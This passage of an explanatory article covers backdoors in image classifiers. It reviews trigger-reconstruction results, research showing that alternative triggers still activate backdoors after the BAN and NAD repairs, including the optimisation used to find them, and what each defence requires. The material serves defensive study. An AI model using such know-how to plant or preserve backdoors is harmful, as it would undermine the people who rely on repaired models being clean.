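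A side experiment shows how much worse inversion performs on triggers of that kind. Members of the programme entered a 2024 competition in which one image model had 16 backdoors. Their method reconstructed each trigger, then used one AI model to describe it in words and another to redraw it. One hundred people then tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table covers the 12 triggers that the competitors knew in advance.

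| Type of trigger | Examples | Attack success rate | Average share of people who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley, clownfish | 92–98% | 59% |
| Object in the scene | Fork, doughnut | 31–43% | 63% |
| Style over the whole picture | Wood grain, elephant skin | 82–100% | 12.5% |

On average, people recognised the method's reconstructions of style triggers exactly as often as they would have by guessing, although these triggers worked very reliably. The method had been designed for patches, but it came second overall, and most other competitors also did badly on styles. A style that covers the picture is much more like a photo filter or full makeup than a sticker is. However, a detector may flag a model without producing a reconstruction that people can recognise.

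Like Isolate Trigger, the programme's detectors encountered "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model has learned from ordinary data and that an attacker could exploit. Reese and colleagues state that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a treated model is clean.

### Removing the trigger but not the backdoor

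That uncertainty comes partly from how researchers measure repairs. They usually check that the original trigger no longer works, as Sun and colleagues did when they reported attack success rates below 3%. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong check, because other inputs can activate the same backdoor.

Their argument concerns feature space. Take the average feature vector of many clean pictures, μ(clean), and the average after adding the trigger, μ(trig). The backdoor direction is the line from one to the other, scaled to length 1:

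d = (μ(trig) − μ(clean)) / ‖μ(trig) − μ(clean)‖

The last layer of the network scores each label by multiplying the feature vector by that label's weights. In a backdoored model, the target's weights point strongly along *d*, so moving any picture's vector in that direction raises the target's score and hardly affects the other labels' scores. The trigger used in training is only one of many changes to the pixels that can cause that movement. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the networks in these experiments compress them into 512 features, so very different pictures can have similar feature vectors.

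Abad and colleagues checked the direction by moving the vectors of 100 clean pictures along it without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target rose from about 7% to 90% at six tenths of the distance the real trigger would have moved them, and to almost 100% at the full distance. They call the existence of alternative triggers a theoretical certainty, but their argument relies on assumptions, including that the trigger shifts most pictures in roughly the same direction.

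To find such inputs, they alter each picture in small steps to increase

−loss(t, f(x)) + β · (φ(x) · d)

where *φ(x)* is the picture's feature vector, *t* the target label and *β* a weight. The first term makes the model answer with the target, and the second moves the vector along the backdoor direction. They then applied two existing repairs to backdoored CIFAR-10 models and searched again. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD is the guided retraining that Hou and colleagues tried on M-to-N models. Chance level is 10%.

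| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | New inputs after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New inputs after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of over 90% for alternative triggers after defences, but none of these eight results reaches that. The researchers got higher rates when they retrained the models on the new inputs with correct labels and then searched again. When this second search was allowed its largest changes, at least 99% of the inputs it found worked for three of the four backdoors in a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. For the fourth, the input-aware backdoor, 74% worked.

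### Alternative triggers or ordinary adversarial examples?

Adversarial examples also fool models without a backdoor, so a new input that produces the target's name does not prove that the backdoor survived. Abad and colleagues distinguish inputs that use the backdoor from ordinary adversarial examples by measuring alignment, which is how far an input moves the feature vector along the backdoor direction. In every setting, their search scored higher on alignment than an ordinary targeted attack, which is optimised only to produce the target's name and can move the vector in any direction that does so.

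That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because their search explicitly rewards alignment and would score well on it in any case. The backdoor direction may also overlap with the direction in which genuine pictures of the target lie, since both raise the same score. Running the two attacks on clean models would have been more informative, but Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers, which had no effect. If the targeted attacks also succeeded 80% of the time on clean models, we could learn little about backdoors from the results after BAN and NAD.

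When they attacked backdoored models without choosing a target label, the backdoor's label was among the least common wrong answers. A defender who tries untargeted adversarial attacks and sees no preference for any label therefore can't conclude that the model is clean.

The new inputs are also impractical as triggers. Abad and colleagues compute each one separately for a single picture, using the model's internal gradients, and leave a universal version to future work, so an impostor can't wear one in front of a door camera. An attacker with a copy of the repaired model and a way to upload files could use one, but could probably fool a clean model too. The study is more useful as a warning about repairs than as a new attack. None of its data shows faces, so it is unknown whether a model repaired against one kind of glasses or makeup would still respond to a similar kind. The *Lilith* experiments,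 in which variants of a trigger worked without appearing in training, give some reason to expect that it would.

### What each defender needs

The choice of defence often depends on what the defender has access to rather than on which method is best. According to AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, the TrojAI programme manager said the researchers assumed access to the model's weights. The programme did not cover searches for poisoned training data because many organisations get their models from outside and never see that data.

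| Defence | Training data | Model weights | Clean images | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Yes | Defender trains the model | No | |
| Neural Cleanse | No | Yes | Yes | |
| STRIP | No | No | Yes, for blending | Name probabilities from the model |
| Isolate Trigger | No | Yes | Yes, enough to train a second model | |
| BAN, as tested | No | Yes | Yes, equal to 5% of the training set | |
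| NAD, as tested | No | Yes | Yes, a full clean dataset | |
| Weight analysis in TrojAI | No | Yes | No | Works best with reference models |
| TRIM | No | No | No | Many queries per photograph, plus software to outline and repaint regions |

Some of these requirements undermine the reason for using the defence. In Abad and colleagues' tests, NAD relied on a teacher trained on the whole clean dataset, and a defender who has such a teacher could use it instead. Isolate Trigger has a milder form of this problem, because its second model must capture facial features well enough to cancel them out, yet Sun and colleagues describe the defender's clean data as limited.

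TRIM has the fewest requirements of these defences and offers the least protection. Like STRIP, it can act only once someone presents the trigger, and it leaves the backdoor in place. It is also designed for models that output a label. A door system that accepts or rejects a match provides less information, although the defender could check whether a match disappears when one region of the image is removed.

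When the trigger is a facial feature, a defender's clean images may contain it. Photographs without white squares are easy to collect, but any ordinary collection contains smiles, raised eyebrows and makeup. This could help the defender, because a repair needs correctly labelled photographs of smiling people to break the link between a smile and the target, and the defender can collect them without reconstructing the trigger.
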